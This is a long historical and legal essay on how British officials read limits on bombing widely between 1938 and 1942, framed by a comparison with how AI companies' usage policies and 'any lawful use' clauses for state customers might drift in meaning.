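# Military necessity, dual-use targets and AI usage policies: how limits on bombing were read widely in wartime, and whether limits on AI use by states drift the same way

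## Legal limits on bombing, AI usage policies, and the question that links them

Under the central rule of the law of war, armed forces may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians. Several governments professed some version of this rule before the Second World War, and some of them then bombed whole cities. In Britain the change took less than four years. On 21 June 1938 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that deliberate attacks on civilians broke international law, and that a policy of winning a war by demoralising civilians from the air was "absolutely contrary" to it (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1938). By February 1942 British bombers had orders to make the morale of German civilians their primary object. According to Air Ministry papers in *The Crisis of Strategic Bombing*, part of the British official history, their aiming points were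 the built-up areas of towns, not the dockyards or factories in them.

The government never renounced the rule. In March 1943 Richard Stokes, a Labour MP, asked whether airmen had ever had instructions to bomb areas instead of purely military targets. The air secretary, Sir Archibald Sinclair, replied that the targets were "always military", but that bombing them at night necessarily meant bombing the area around them (Hansard, 1943). That December, Stokes suggested that the smallest target was by now probably 16 square miles. Sinclair told him that policy had not changed and, when Stokes pressed him about Berlin, listed the city's railways, inland port and aircraft firms (Hansard, *Bombing Policy*).

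The puzzle is how a limit can remain formally in force while the conduct it seemed to rule out becomes routine. AI companies now publish limits on what customers, including armed forces and intelligence agencies, may do with their models. Some companies make exceptions for governments, and some contracts allow "any lawful use". Such terms may also come to be read more broadly when the customer is a state. They may not, though, because a company's terms and the law of war differ in who writes them, who can change them and what happens when somebody ignores them.

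### The legal terms

*Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out three basic rules for fighting: distinction, proportionality and precautions. IHL is international humanitarian law, the modern name for the law of war. To see how all three rules apply, suppose a factory that fills artillery shells stands across the road from a block of flats.

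Distinction is the duty to direct attacks at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.

A military objective is an object that an attacker may lawfully hit. Since a 1977 treaty, the object must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A shell factory meets both conditions while it is running. If the army removed the machines last year and has no plans to return, bombing the empty building offers no military advantage, so it is no longer a military objective. According to ICRC's *International humanitarian law and policy*, any object outside the definition is a civilian object, so there is no category in between. But an object's status can change with its use. If the army starts storing shells in the basement of a block of flats, the building may become a military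 objective while families still live upstairs.

Proportionality applies when an attacker aims at the factory but expects the bomb to kill people across the road. The attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to this law, stresses that this weighing comes only after the target has been found to be military, because deliberately bombing the flats is illegal however few people are at home. Its paraphrase of the test is a little stricter than the treaty, since it describes a ban on attacks where the risk to civilians is "larger than" the expected advantage, while the treaty says "excessive". There is no agreed scale for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, so two careful lawyers can apply the same rule and disagree. Precautions are the practical steps that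 accompany these rules, such as checking the target or choosing an hour when the street is empty.

Military necessity has two meanings, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble. As a principle, it permits the force needed to defeat the enemy. As a plea, it claims that this need excuses breaking a rule. *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) quotes an early statement of the principle from the Lieber Code, the instructions issued to Union armies in the American Civil War. The Code allowed measures "indispensable for securing the ends of the war", provided that they were also lawful. The plea leaves out the requirement that they be lawful. A commander makes this plea by flattening the whole street and explaining that cloud and anti-aircraft fire left no other way to stop the shells. This method is area bombing, which aims at a built-up area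 rather than a particular installation.

Proportionality had no treaty form until 1977, so officials in 1942 had no treaty rule of that name to bend, but they did have similar ideas. Chamberlain spoke of "reasonable care" for civilians near a target, and a draft code drawn up at The Hague in 1923 would have required attackers near the front to weigh the importance of a troop concentration against the danger to civilians. No state ratified that code, as Gray recounts in *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*. Wartime officials mostly stretched the terms "military objective" and "necessity". They argued that a town was a target, or that there was no other way to hit the target inside it, more than they argued that civilian deaths were low enough.

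How much the law limited bombing at the time is disputed. Hathaway and her co-authors hold that before the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the law barred only useless violence against civilians and largely permitted violence that was useful. That is hard to reconcile with what Chamberlain told Parliament, though he conceded in the same speech that there was no agreed international code for air warfare.

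### Two meanings of "dual-use"

"Dual-use" began as an export-control term for goods and technology with both civilian and military applications, which a government might not want sold abroad without a licence. Hathaway and colleagues find it in common use there by the late 1970s. The earliest discussion they could identify of dual-use objects as targets is in a long 1990 guide to air war by W. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army. In targeting, a dual-use object is one that serves both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station that supplies a hospital and a radar site.

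Calling something dual-use has legal consequences in export control, where an exporter may need a licence and officials can ask who is buying and why, but it has none in targeting. The US Defense Department's manual has no category between military objectives and everything else, so calling a power station dual-use doesn't settle whether it is a lawful target.

Hathaway and colleagues suspect that the label has still made attackers less reluctant to hit things civilians depend on, by making those things seem suspect. They present this only as how things appear, and it would be difficult to prove. They are most worried about war-sustaining objects, such as oil wells or banks, which support an enemy's war effort only indirectly, often through money. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, also call the concept misleading in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose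 Objects* (2026). But they argue that oil refineries and other infrastructure have long been recognised targets, and that an object can qualify because of its intended future use, even before any military use. Both groups agree that "dual-use" is not a legal category, but they disagree about whether the range of lawful targets has grown.

A general-purpose AI model is dual-use in the export-control sense, whether or not a particular government requires a licence for it. Alcala and Nasu describe how a 3D printer can switch from making prosthetics to making fighter-jet parts when someone loads a different file. Switching a language model's use is even easier, since the user only has to type a different request. The same model that summarises a hospital's discharge notes can summarise intercepted messages.

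Unlike the model it houses, a data centre is a physical object that an enemy could bomb, and it could be dual-use in the targeting sense. Alcala and Nasu argue that a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to show an intended future use, so an AI company's defence contract might bear on whether its servers are a lawful target. The data centre would still have to meet the second half of the definition, and destroying one site may bring no definite advantage if copies of the same data or spare computing power exist elsewhere. AI usage policies, though, concern what customers do with the model, so the export-control sense of "dual-use" is the relevant one for them.

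### Usage policies, government exceptions and "any lawful use"

An AI company's usage policy states what its models may not be used for. It is separate from any technical controls the company adds, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Because one model can serve so many purposes, many of the limits have to be set with words like "weapons" or "surveillance", and somebody has to decide what those words cover.

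A government exception lets chosen state customers do what a company's general policy forbids other customers to do. For example, a company might bar surveillance but let an intelligence agency analyse foreign communications. The exception can be narrow or broad, and may or may not be public.

An "any lawful use" clause goes further by letting a state customer use the model for whatever the law allows, with no further limit set by the company. This wording is at issue between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense. Such a clause connects limits on AI use to limits on bombing directly, rather than only by analogy. If an air force uses a model to help choose targets under this clause, the limits on that use are distinction, military objective and proportionality, as the air force's lawyers read them. Any looseness in those terms therefore also loosens the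 contract's limits.

### How a limit fails

Limits fail in at least three ways. In a breach, the party bound by a limit does what it forbids. In an open amendment, someone loosens the limit by changing its wording. In interpretive drift, the wording stays the same, but people read it as permitting more.

Suppose a usage policy bars customers from using a model "to develop weapons". A defence ministry that has accepted this term and asks the model to design a warhead is in breach. If the company deletes the term or adds an exception for allied ministries, that is open amendment. Drift occurs if the ministry uses the model to schedule bomber maintenance, later to sort drone footage, and later still to rank targets, and its lawyers conclude at each step that the use does not "develop" a weapon. This can happen without anyone lying, because each reading is arguable and close to the one before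 it.

Three questions help to tell these apart. Did the wording change? Who decided what it meant? Could anyone else review that decision?

The question about wording has to be asked of the text that actually binds. A confidential government contract can replace a company's public policy while the public page stays the same, and to outsiders this amendment looks like drift or breach. The question of who decides identifies self-judging limits, where the party bound by a limit also decides how it applies. Review separates drift from breach in practice. A court or inspector with access to the facts can accept a wide reading or find that the conduct was a breach. Without such a reviewer, the party can nearly always present its conduct as an interpretation.

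The British case shows how much these questions can settle. The public wording did not change, and Sinclair insisted that it had not. Gray quotes the Air Ministry telling its commanders in August 1939 that target policy was "a matter for decision by the government". Parliament could ask questions, but when Stokes asked how large an area of Berlin a load of heavy bombs would fall across, Sinclair refused to answer because he said it would help the enemy. All of this is consistent with drift. The directive of February 1942 is harder to reconcile with drift, because it aimed to demoralise civilians by bombing, which Chamberlain had described as illegal, and only a strange reading of his speech would allow it. On this evidence, it is at least as accurate to say that Britain breached the limit while giving the public a reassuring account. Whether it was drift or breach depends largely on what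 officials told one another in private.

Showing that a meaning drifted also requires evidence that it was once narrower, and for Britain that evidence exists. Gray reports that in September 1938 the Air Council, which ran the air force, confined Bomber Command at the opening of a war to objectives that were military "on the narrowest interpretation of the term". In 1939, before the war began, officials planned to start with a narrow reading and move to a broader one later. But the Air Council's reasons in 1938 were reasons of policy. It wanted to keep neutral opinion on Britain's side and give the enemy no pretext for retaliation. If the narrow reading was only ever a temporary choice, then part of what followed was the lifting of a restraint, and "drift" overstates how much anyone's view of the law changed.

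For AI, the answers depend on the kind of term. Under an ordinary usage policy, the company writes the limit, interprets it, and can cut off a customer who ignores it. The customer therefore doesn't judge its own compliance, at least on paper, although a company with a large government contract has an interest in reading the limit generously. The company can also rewrite its policy in an afternoon, which no government can do to a treaty, so its limits may be more likely to loosen through open amendment than through reinterpretation. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the customer's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, and their decision may be final if nobody outside can see how the AI is used.

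The quality of the evidence is very uneven. Treaties, drafts and military manuals give the wording of the limits on bombing. British and American archives show officials explaining what they took that wording to allow, which is about as direct as evidence of drift gets, though it covers only those who wrote down their reasoning. Trial records show how judges later assessed the plea of necessity, mostly when the losing side raised it. Strike data since 1991 record what air forces hit but much less about why. Psychologists have run experiments on how people apply vague limits, but in settings very unlike a wartime air ministry. For AI, anyone can compare published policies from one year to the next, and contracts and court filings reveal some of what those policies leave out. Evidence of how states actually use the models is the scarcest, because the agencies that hold it classify much of their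 work.

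## What the law on bombing said in 1939, and how widely it could be read

When war broke out in September 1939, no treaty in force between the main belligerents dealt specifically with bombing from aircraft. Their lawyers had to work with rules written for artillery and warships, a draft code that no state had adopted, and recent statements by politicians. All of these restricted the attacker, but the restrictions depended on words that a government could read widely.

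### Necessity and the undefended town

The Lieber Code required necessary measures to be lawful as well, but this limit was weaker than it looks because the usages of war in 1863 permitted so much. As Hathaway and colleagues recount, the Code let an army destroy property, cut off the enemy's food, and starve unarmed people along with soldiers if this would bring a quicker surrender. It prohibited poison, torture to extract confessions, and suffering inflicted for its own sake or for revenge. Harmless citizens were to be left in peace only as far as the commander could "afford to grant in the overruling demands of a vigorous war", and the commander himself judged how far that was. General Sherman's march from Atlanta to the sea in 1864 wrecked railways, mills and food stores across a strip up to 60 miles wide, and Hathaway and her co-authors regard it as consistent with the Code.

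A declaration signed in Brussels in 1874 was tighter, banning the destruction of enemy property unless the necessity of war "imperatively demanded" it. Article 23(g) of the Hague regulations on land war, which states agreed in 1899 and revised in 1907, kept this exception in almost the same words. Because necessity is part of the rule, a commander who burns a farm under Article 23(g) is claiming to have followed the rule, not to have had an excuse for breaking it. "Imperatively" sets a strict standard, but nobody is assigned under the article to check whether the need was real.

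Article 25 of the same regulations prohibits the bombardment of "towns, villages, dwellings, or buildings which are undefended", with no exception for necessity. In 1907 the delegates added the phrase "by whatever means", which extended the ban to aircraft. *Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, a comment from the time, prints the old and new wordings together. In November 1911, during that war, an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, threw a grenade from his aeroplane at a camp near Tripoli. *Governing from Above* (Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira, 2020) describes this as the first recorded bombing from an aeroplane. A separate declaration against dropping explosives from balloons and the like didn't bind Italy or Turkey in that war, since it applied only if every belligerent had joined it. But both countries had signed the convention that contained Article 25.

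Article 25 depended on the word "undefended", which the delegates had left undefined. *The dark legacy of Nuremberg* (von Bernstorff and Mensching, 2023) describes the rival readings. The French jurist Paul Fauchille and the British air-law writer J. M. Spaight considered a town defended if it housed troops and defence works. Under the wording of the 1913 manual on naval war by the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, a town counted as defended only if it was actually defending itself. James Garner proposed in 1923 that a town was defended against air attack only if it had guns built for vertical fire and its defenders used them.

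An attacker could bombard a defended town as a whole. Under Article 26 the commander was to warn the authorities first, except in an assault, and under Article 27 he was to spare hospitals, churches and similar buildings. This made rough sense for an army on the ground, which shells a town to get in and has little reason to shell one it can walk into. A bomber crew, however, wants to destroy something in the town, not to occupy it.

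### From towns to objectives

The 1907 convention on naval bombardment repeated the ban on attacking undefended places, but Article 2 exempted military works, arms depots, warships in harbour, and "workshops or plant which could be utilized for the needs" of the enemy's forces. During the First World War, some lawyers argued that this exemption should also cover air raids because aircraft, like warships, bombard to destroy. Von Bernstorff and Mensching object that this contradicted both the wording of Article 25 and the negotiations that produced it. The French writers Mérignhac and Lémonon had also held in 1921 that bombing an undefended place was illegal, whether by land or by air.

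Governments on both sides also got round the rule by calling their raids reprisals, which meant breaking the law in answer to an enemy's breach. This let them say that bombing civilians was wrong while they bombed cities. Towards the end of the war, military strategists were arguing that raids could weaken the enemy's industrial workforce, and lawyers soon argued that the workers' "morale" was itself a military objective.

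The most serious attempt to define the term was a 62-article code of air warfare, drafted by lawyers from six countries and included in the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923). Article 22 prohibited bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing" civilians. Article 24 limited bombing to military objectives, defined as objects whose destruction would bring a "distinct military advantage" (another English version has "obvious" instead of "distinct").

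The phrase "military objective" came from the British. The American draft had instead listed what aircraft could and could not bomb, and the American delegation complained that the general phrase left too much to the individual commander. The finished article had both a definition and a list, which covered military forces, works and depots, "important and well-known centres" of arms production, and transport lines in military use.

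Away from the fighting on land, Article 24 also banned all bombing of towns, and aircraft that could not hit a listed objective without indiscriminately bombing civilians "must abstain". Attackers could weigh troop concentrations against the danger to civilians only close to the fighting. A state that broke these rules would owe compensation.

The rules still had gaps. Article 22 depended on the attacker's purpose, which an attacker can misdescribe. Almost any main railway carries some soldiers in wartime. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) noted that the rules never defined aerial bombardment, though it considered them the best thinking so far on the subject.

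### The principles of 1938 and the promises of 1939

Chamberlain's speech of 21 June 1938 was much shorter. He offered "three rules of international law or three principles", a slightly hedged description. They banned deliberate attacks on civilians, required targets to be legitimate military objectives and "capable of identification", and imposed a duty of reasonable care.

In September the Assembly of the League of Nations, the interwar forerunner of the United Nations, adopted a resolution along the same lines. The Assembly called the intentional bombing of civilian populations illegal, required objectives to be identifiable, and said attackers must not bomb the neighbouring population "through negligence". It described these principles as a necessary basis for later regulations, which could mean either that the law already existed and needed only detail, or that the real regulation was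 still to come.

No regulation had been adopted by 1 September 1939, when President Roosevelt asked the European governments to promise publicly that they would not bomb civilians or "unfortified cities". Hitler agreed, and said that he had ordered his air force to keep to military objects. Britain and France replied that their commanders could bombard only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word", which implied that the term could also be read more widely. All the promises were conditional, and each government would decide for itself whether the enemy had released it from its promise. Roosevelt had proposed that each side's restraint should depend on the other's, Hitler made his order depend on the enemy's conduct, and the Allies reserved the right to act as they saw fit if Germany did not observe the same limits.

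### An arms factory in a crowded district

The shell factory from the earlier example shows how much the choice of test matters if the factory is in a crowded district of an industrial city that is 200 miles behind the front and has no troops or guns.

Read literally, Article 25 forbids an enemy to bomb anything in the city while it is undefended, even a factory that makes half the army's shells. If the city installs anti-aircraft guns, it becomes defended on the reading that Fauchille and Spaight favoured. The enemy may then bombard it after a warning, provided that he tries to spare the hospitals and churches, and the block of flats across the road has no particular protection. On the Institut's stricter reading, whether the city counts as defended may depend on whether the guns are firing. The city therefore has either complete protection or very little, and it can lose complete protection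 by trying to defend itself against bombers.

Under the "military objective" test, the guns don't affect the factory's status. By analogy with the naval convention, the factory is a lawful target even in a city with no defences. So, arguably, is a bicycle works, because an army "could" use bicycles. The flats are not a target. The newer test therefore gave civilians in defended cities more protection, but it exposed those in undefended cities, who had previously been safe from any lawful raid, to lawful raids on nearby factories.

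Under the 1923 draft, the bicycle works is not a lawful target, since it is hardly an important and well-known centre of arms production. The factory is still a lawful target, but the crew must also be able to hit it. They may attack by day if they can place their bombs on the factory, but they must not attack if they can come only at night and their bombs would fall all over the district.

Chamberlain's 1938 principles contain no list of objectives and no duty to call off an attack. Suppose a night crew find a factory and aim at it as carefully as they can, knowing that most of their bombs will land on housing. They are neither deliberately attacking civilians nor being careless. The principles do not have to be read as forbidding this, though I think most readers in 1938 would have found it natural to say that nobody taking reasonable care would bomb in those conditions. The principles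 therefore left a government more room to bomb industrial cities at night than the 1923 draft did, and Sinclair used that room in his wartime answers to Stokes. Neither text supported making the district itself the target.

### Two arbitral awards against Germany

Judges applied the old rules to aircraft at least twice between the wars. The peace settlement with Germany had created arbitral tribunals to hear private claims for damage. Abraham Coenca's family firm in Salonika claimed 32,253 gold drachmas for 260 sacks of coffee lost in a warehouse fire after a German Zeppelin raid in January 1916. Greece was still neutral, but British and French forces had occupied the city.

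In *Coenca frères c. Etat Allemand* (1927), the Greek-German tribunal in Paris (Tribunal arbitral mixte gréco-allemand) accepted that Germany was entitled to fight in Greece because Germany's enemies had violated Greek neutrality, but held that Germany still had to obey the rules of war. The airship had attacked at night, from about 3,000 metres, without warning. The tribunal conceded that the duty to warn in Article 26 was written for land war, but held that it expressed a common legal opinion and saw no reason not to apply it to attacks from the air.

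Germany replied that an air raid depends on surprise. The tribunal answered that if this was true militarily, it did not entitle aircraft to bomb without warning but meant that such bombing was generally inadmissible. Germany also argued that the crew knew where the fortifications and munitions depots were. The tribunal found that darkness, altitude and the city's blackout must have prevented the crew from aiming precisely enough to spare homes and warehouses. It held the raid illegal and Germany liable, and left the amount Germany owed to be decided later.

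The tribunal read the old rules about as strictly as possible. Applied consistently, its reading would have ruled out most night bombing of blacked-out cities. A German lawyer, von Elbe, attacked the award in a note published with it in 1931. He pointed out that both sides had ignored the duty to warn throughout the war, so there could hardly be a common opinion in its favour, and that Greece had never ratified the land regulations. He thought Article 26 made sense only when an attacker wanted to capture a town, since a warning might then produce a surrender. Almost all the legal writers agreed with him that a raid meant to destroy something needed no warning. His criticism is strong on that point, but it doesn't affect the finding about accuracy. Even without Article 26, the tribunal could have found that a crew who could not tell a munitions depot from a coffee warehouse had failed to respect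 civilian property as far as possible.

The other award, *Kiriadolou v. Germany* (1930), concerned the bombing of Bucharest. According to the summary in the law reports, the tribunal applied the rules on both land and naval bombardment to aircraft, and drew the distinction between bombarding to occupy and bombarding to destroy that von Elbe had relied on. The two awards show that lawyers could apply the pre-war rules to air raids without a new treaty, but not that governments accepted the result. The tribunals judged the raids of a defeated country, in claims for money, and no comparable panel judged British or French raids.

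### Stretched, permissive or written to permit

Scholars still disagree about what kind of law this was, and the disagreement decides what one can say happened to it in the war.

Von Bernstorff and Mensching argue that the law on bombing was restrictive. They read Articles 25 to 27 as embodying the principle of distinction, and Article 25 as a relatively clear protection against bombing. In their account, lawyers began to weaken the law when they borrowed the naval exception, and then widened "military objective" to include industry, workers and morale. They quote Spaight, who wrote in 1938 that international law "must move with the times" and accept that the old division between combatants and non-combatants had gone. Even so, they see the declarations of 1938 and 1939 as proof that governments still recognised distinction as law. Most of their article concerns what followed, especially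 the failure to prosecute bombing at Nuremberg.

Hathaway and colleagues see the legal limits as much weaker to begin with. They trace a distinction between useless and useful violence from the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius through the Lieber Code to the Hague regulations, which banned "unnecessary suffering" and so left useful violence largely lawful. They call the 1923 effort to regulate air warfare largely ineffective, and note that states regularly attacked gasworks, steelworks and power plants in the First World War.

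In *The Legitimation of Violence*, Af Jochnick and Normand (1994) make the harsher claim that states formulated the laws of war "deliberately to privilege military necessity", and that these laws have made violence respectable instead of restraining it. Hathaway and her co-authors, by contrast, think the treaties after 1945 changed the law's character. Af Jochnick and Normand see the same pattern continuing into the 1991 Gulf War, though they think effective humanitarian limits may be possible.

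Parks, the US Army lawyer, wrote in his 1990 guide that the 1923 rules died an "ignominious death" because they laid down black-and-white rules for a combat environment full of "shades of grey". The night raid on the factory is a fair example, because bombing accuracy is a matter of degree but the words "must abstain" are absolute. The draft was not black and white throughout, though, since it weighed military importance against danger to civilians near the front. The Coenca tribunal's reasoning also counts against Parks's objection, because if a method of attack cannot comply with the rule, that may be a reason to give it up.

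The texts show that the law was not empty and that it prohibited some useful violence. Article 25, for example, banned destroying an arms factory in an undefended city, though doing so would have been very useful. Hathaway and colleagues mention this ban themselves, so their claim depends heavily on the word "largely".

The texts are also awkward for von Bernstorff and Mensching. The Hague regulations allowed general bombardment of a defended town, as both writers acknowledge, and still let an army starve a besieged one. The two also hold that a rule gets its meaning from how courts and lawyers use it. If so, it is hard to treat the 1907 reading as the true one and the 1918 reading as a distortion of it. They can point out that governments reaffirmed the protection of civilians on the eve of war. But apart from Roosevelt's reference to unfortified cities, governments mostly reaffirmed the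 rule about military objectives, which by then had largely displaced the rule about undefended towns.

Af Jochnick and Normand's argument depends on what the drafters intended, which the wording cannot show. Their best evidence is what states did with the drafts. The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons barely restricted the great powers, because none of them yet had a fleet of bombers. None of them adopted the 1923 code, which would have restricted them heavily. Mensching (2022), in *Luftkrieg und Recht*, a history of the law of air warfare, also finds that law played only a subordinate part in containing air warfare. This is evidence that the law was weak, but weak law can result from honest disagreement as well as from design.

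The texts also cannot settle whether the 1923 rules were binding as customary law. A rule becomes customary law when states follow it because they believe the law requires them to. The historian Heinz Marcus Hanke holds that the 1923 draft played a decisive part in forming such law before the Second World War. But M. W. Royse concluded in 1928 that belligerents in the First World War had generally bombed military objectives wherever they found them, apparently regardless of the harm to civilians. Whether the speeches of 1938 and 1939 outweigh that record depends on whether the speakers meant what they said, and the evidence for that is in their private papers.

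Every public statement of 1938 and 1939 ruled out attacking civilians as such, and the only way to reconcile the bombing of morale with those statements was to call morale a military objective. No text classed it as one, but the term had no binding definition, and in 1939 there was nobody who could hear a dispute about it while the war was on. The Coenca firm, for example, got its hearing eleven years after the raid, and only because Germany had lost.

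## British records: how the bomber force moved from factories to city centres

The Air Ministry's files hold most of the orders that shifted British bombing from warships at sea to the centres of German towns, often with the letters officers exchanged about them. Readers can use these files to trace how the word "military" was used from one order to the next. Webster and Frankland (1961) had full access to them for the official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*.

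### From the narrowest reading to the broadest

On 22 August 1939 the Air Council sent its commanders instructions on bombardment. Gray recounts that Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, had objected that the narrow reading of "military objective" planned for the start of the war would alarm Britain's allies. The instructions still repeated that bombarding civilians was illegal, and until the spring of 1940 Bomber Command did little over Germany except attack warships and drop leaflets. Sir Cyril Newall, the head of the air force, had never expected the restraint to last. When he submitted the 1938 version of the instructions for approval, he said that Britain could not be the first "to take the gloves off".

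Restraint also suited Britain, because Germany had the stronger air force and Bomber Command needed time to grow. In October 1939 Newall telegraphed the British air commander in France that German bombing in Poland had released Britain from the August instructions and from its promise to Roosevelt. He wrote that Britain's actions now depended entirely on expediency, by which he meant saving aircraft, avoiding retaliation and keeping neutral countries friendly. The government did not act on this view for another seven months. But Newall considered himself free of the restrictions six weeks into the war, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which officials gradually persuaded themselves to abandon a rule they felt bound by.

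The Air Staff, the Air Ministry's planning officers, most wanted to carry out a daylight attack on key plants in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. On 14 and 18 December 1939 small formations of bombers flew over the North Sea by day and lost half their aircraft each time. Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, who led Bomber Command, concluded that he might lose half the attacking force if he carried out the Ruhr plan. Crews dropping leaflets at night had meanwhile come home almost untouched, so the force began to train for night bombing. In an early trial on 19 March 1940, the ministry ordered fifty bombers to attack a seaplane base on the island of Sylt, which it had chosen because no civilians lived nearby. Forty-one crews claimed to have found and bombed the base, but photographs showed no damage.

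Germany invaded the Low Countries on 10 May 1940 and bombed Rotterdam four days later. On 15 May the War Cabinet allowed attacks east of the Rhine, and that night 99 bombers set out for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr. The previous October, ministers had approved a paper which accepted that such raids would kill women and children. The paper required a similar German act first to justify them, and the bombing of Rotterdam met that condition.

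On 4 June 1940 the Air Staff warned Sir Charles Portal, the new head of Bomber Command, that night bombing must not "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action", which was against government policy. Gray reports that new bombardment instructions of the same date told commanders to interpret "military" in the broadest sense and to include lines of communication that the enemy could use for military purposes. In September 1938 the Air Council had demanded the narrowest interpretation. This is a very clear case of interpretive drift in that the word stayed the same while its meaning widened, but the change was deliberate, since officials chose the wider reading and put it in writing.

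### Essen as a single target

In July 1940 the Air Staff gave Portal a list of aircraft factories and depots to destroy. He replied that average crews could be sure of finding only three of the ten, even by moonlight. He also complained that most of them were in thinly populated country, so bombs that missed "will hit nothing else of importance and do no damage". Under Chamberlain's principles, a factory with no houses around it was close to an ideal target, but Portal considered the lack of houses a drawback. The Air Staff answered that lowering morale was a useful by-product of bombing but could not be decisive in itself.

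The first bombs fell on central London on the night of 24 August, and British bombers attacked Berlin the next night. Churchill, prime minister since May, suggested spreading bombs as widely as possible over German cities. The Air Staff again resisted. On 11 September, four days after the heavy raids on London began, Portal proposed naming twenty German towns by radio and answering each indiscriminate German raid with an indiscriminate raid on one of them. In case the government did not want to announce such a policy, he offered two alternatives. His crews could attack a town like Essen, all of which could "for practical purposes be regarded as a military objective", or they could aim at military targets inside the other towns, knowing that the normal spread of the bombs would devastate the streets around them.

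These three descriptions fit much the same raid. In the first, the town is bombed in reprisal for the Luftwaffe's attacks on London. In the second, the town is itself the objective, and in the third it happens to surround the objective. Portal moved from the first to the other two because of what the government might be willing to say in public. I know of no other document in the British record that shows as plainly how officials could choose a legal description after deciding what to do.

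When Bomber Command asked for permission to attack the "middle of Berlin", with the German War Office and Air Ministry as aiming points, Newall left those buildings out of his reply and wrote "Railway Communications" instead.

Portal succeeded Newall in October 1940, and Sir Richard Peirse took over Bomber Command. Later that month the Air Staff drafted a directive proposing attacks on twenty or thirty towns, chosen by size and by the importance of the "military objectives" in them. Somebody crossed out "military". Under the final text of 30 October, Peirse was to attack oil plants when conditions were good and towns when they were not. Crews were to start fires in a town and then bomb the fires, so that the fire services could not put them out.

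Webster and Frankland think this directive officially ended the fiction that bombers were attacking military objectives within the towns, and they date area bombing from it. Gray holds that the ban on indiscriminate bombing stayed in place until 1942. The instruction to bomb the firemen's work is hard to reconcile with Gray's date. The crossed-out word is also evidence against that date, but weaker evidence than it may seem, because nobody recorded a reason for the deletion and it may have been an ordinary drafting change.

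On the night of 16 December 1940 the force attacked Mannheim in retaliation for German raids on Coventry and Southampton. Photographs showed that the crews had scattered their bombs instead of concentrating them on the town centre. If they could not reliably hit the centre of a town, they had little hope of hitting an oil refinery. Photographs taken on 24 December showed that two oil plants in Gelsenkirchen had escaped major damage, although nearly 300 aircraft had by then aimed about 260 tons of high explosive at them.

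The policy nevertheless turned back towards oil. Portal calculated that 3,400 sorties over four months would put Germany's seventeen main synthetic oil plants out of action, and in January 1941 the government made them the sole primary aim. Bad weather, and then a call to help the navy against submarines, limited the campaign, and crews flew only 221 sorties against the plants in the first three months of the year. By the spring the Air Staff had raised its estimate of the average aiming error at night from 300 yards to about 1,000. In July Portal told a minister who wanted the oil campaign resumed that crews could not hit the plants.

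### Morale becomes the object

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Air Ministry reviewed how British bombers could help. In its directive of 9 July, it identified Germany's weakest points as "the morale of the civilian population" and the inland transport system. For moonless nights it listed towns beside water, including Cologne, Düsseldorf and Duisburg, as suitable for "concentrated and continuous area attacks", presumably because crews could pick out a river in the dark. It had chosen them as congested industrial towns where the psychological effect would be greatest. Towns had been a fallback in October 1940 for when the weather ruled out oil plants, but by July 1941 civilian morale was one of the bombers' two main targets.

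The first systematic check on what the crews were hitting came five weeks later. D. M. Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, studied photographs from night raids at the request of Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. The Butt Report of 18 August 1941 found that fewer than a third of the attacking aircraft had come within five miles of their target. A circle of that radius covers about 78 square miles, so a crew that bombed a different town could still count as successful. Butt also left out aircraft that had turned back or got lost, so the share of all bombers sent out that came within five miles was lower still.

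Senior officers disputed Butt's statistics. In September the Air Staff proposed using 4,000 bombers to destroy 43 German towns with more than 100,000 people each. Portal argued that such a force could win the war in six months, but Churchill doubted it. In November, after heavy losses, the government ordered Bomber Command to conserve its strength until the spring.

The directive of 14 February 1942 ended that pause. It authorised the force to operate "without restriction", which meant that the order to save aircraft no longer applied. Readers sometimes take the phrase as permission to ignore the law, and Gray rightly warns against reading it out of context. More importantly, the directive made "the morale of the enemy civil population", and of industrial workers in particular, the primary object, which no longer included transport. A new radio aid called Gee, with a range of about 350 miles,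 would help crews find the Ruhr towns, and Essen came first on the list.

An appendix to the directive still mentioned dockyards and aircraft factories. The next day Portal wrote to the deputy who had drafted it that he supposed the aiming points were to be "the built up areas, and not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories", and that he wanted this made quite clear. A later reader who saw the appendix without his note could reasonably conclude that Britain had ordered attacks on a list of military objectives.

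Sir Arthur Harris, whom the public associated with area bombing, took over Bomber Command about a week after these events. *Return from the Wilderness*, an article on his moral responsibility, presents him as a scapegoat for people who were more responsible. The dates support that view on the choice of policy, but Harris had served on the Air Staff in 1941 and pursued the policy with conviction for three years.

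### Cherwell's arithmetic

On 30 March 1942 Cherwell sent Churchill a short paper on what bombing could achieve under the new objective. From studies of German raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere, he estimated that one ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would fly about fourteen missions before it was lost, carrying three tons each time, so it would drop roughly 40 tons in total and make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs landed on built-up areas, those 200,000 tons would make between 20 and 40 million people homeless. The 58 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants had a combined population of 22 million.

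Cherwell added that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than losing friends or even relatives, and he had little doubt that the bombing would break the population's spirit. Historians call his memorandum the "dehousing" paper.

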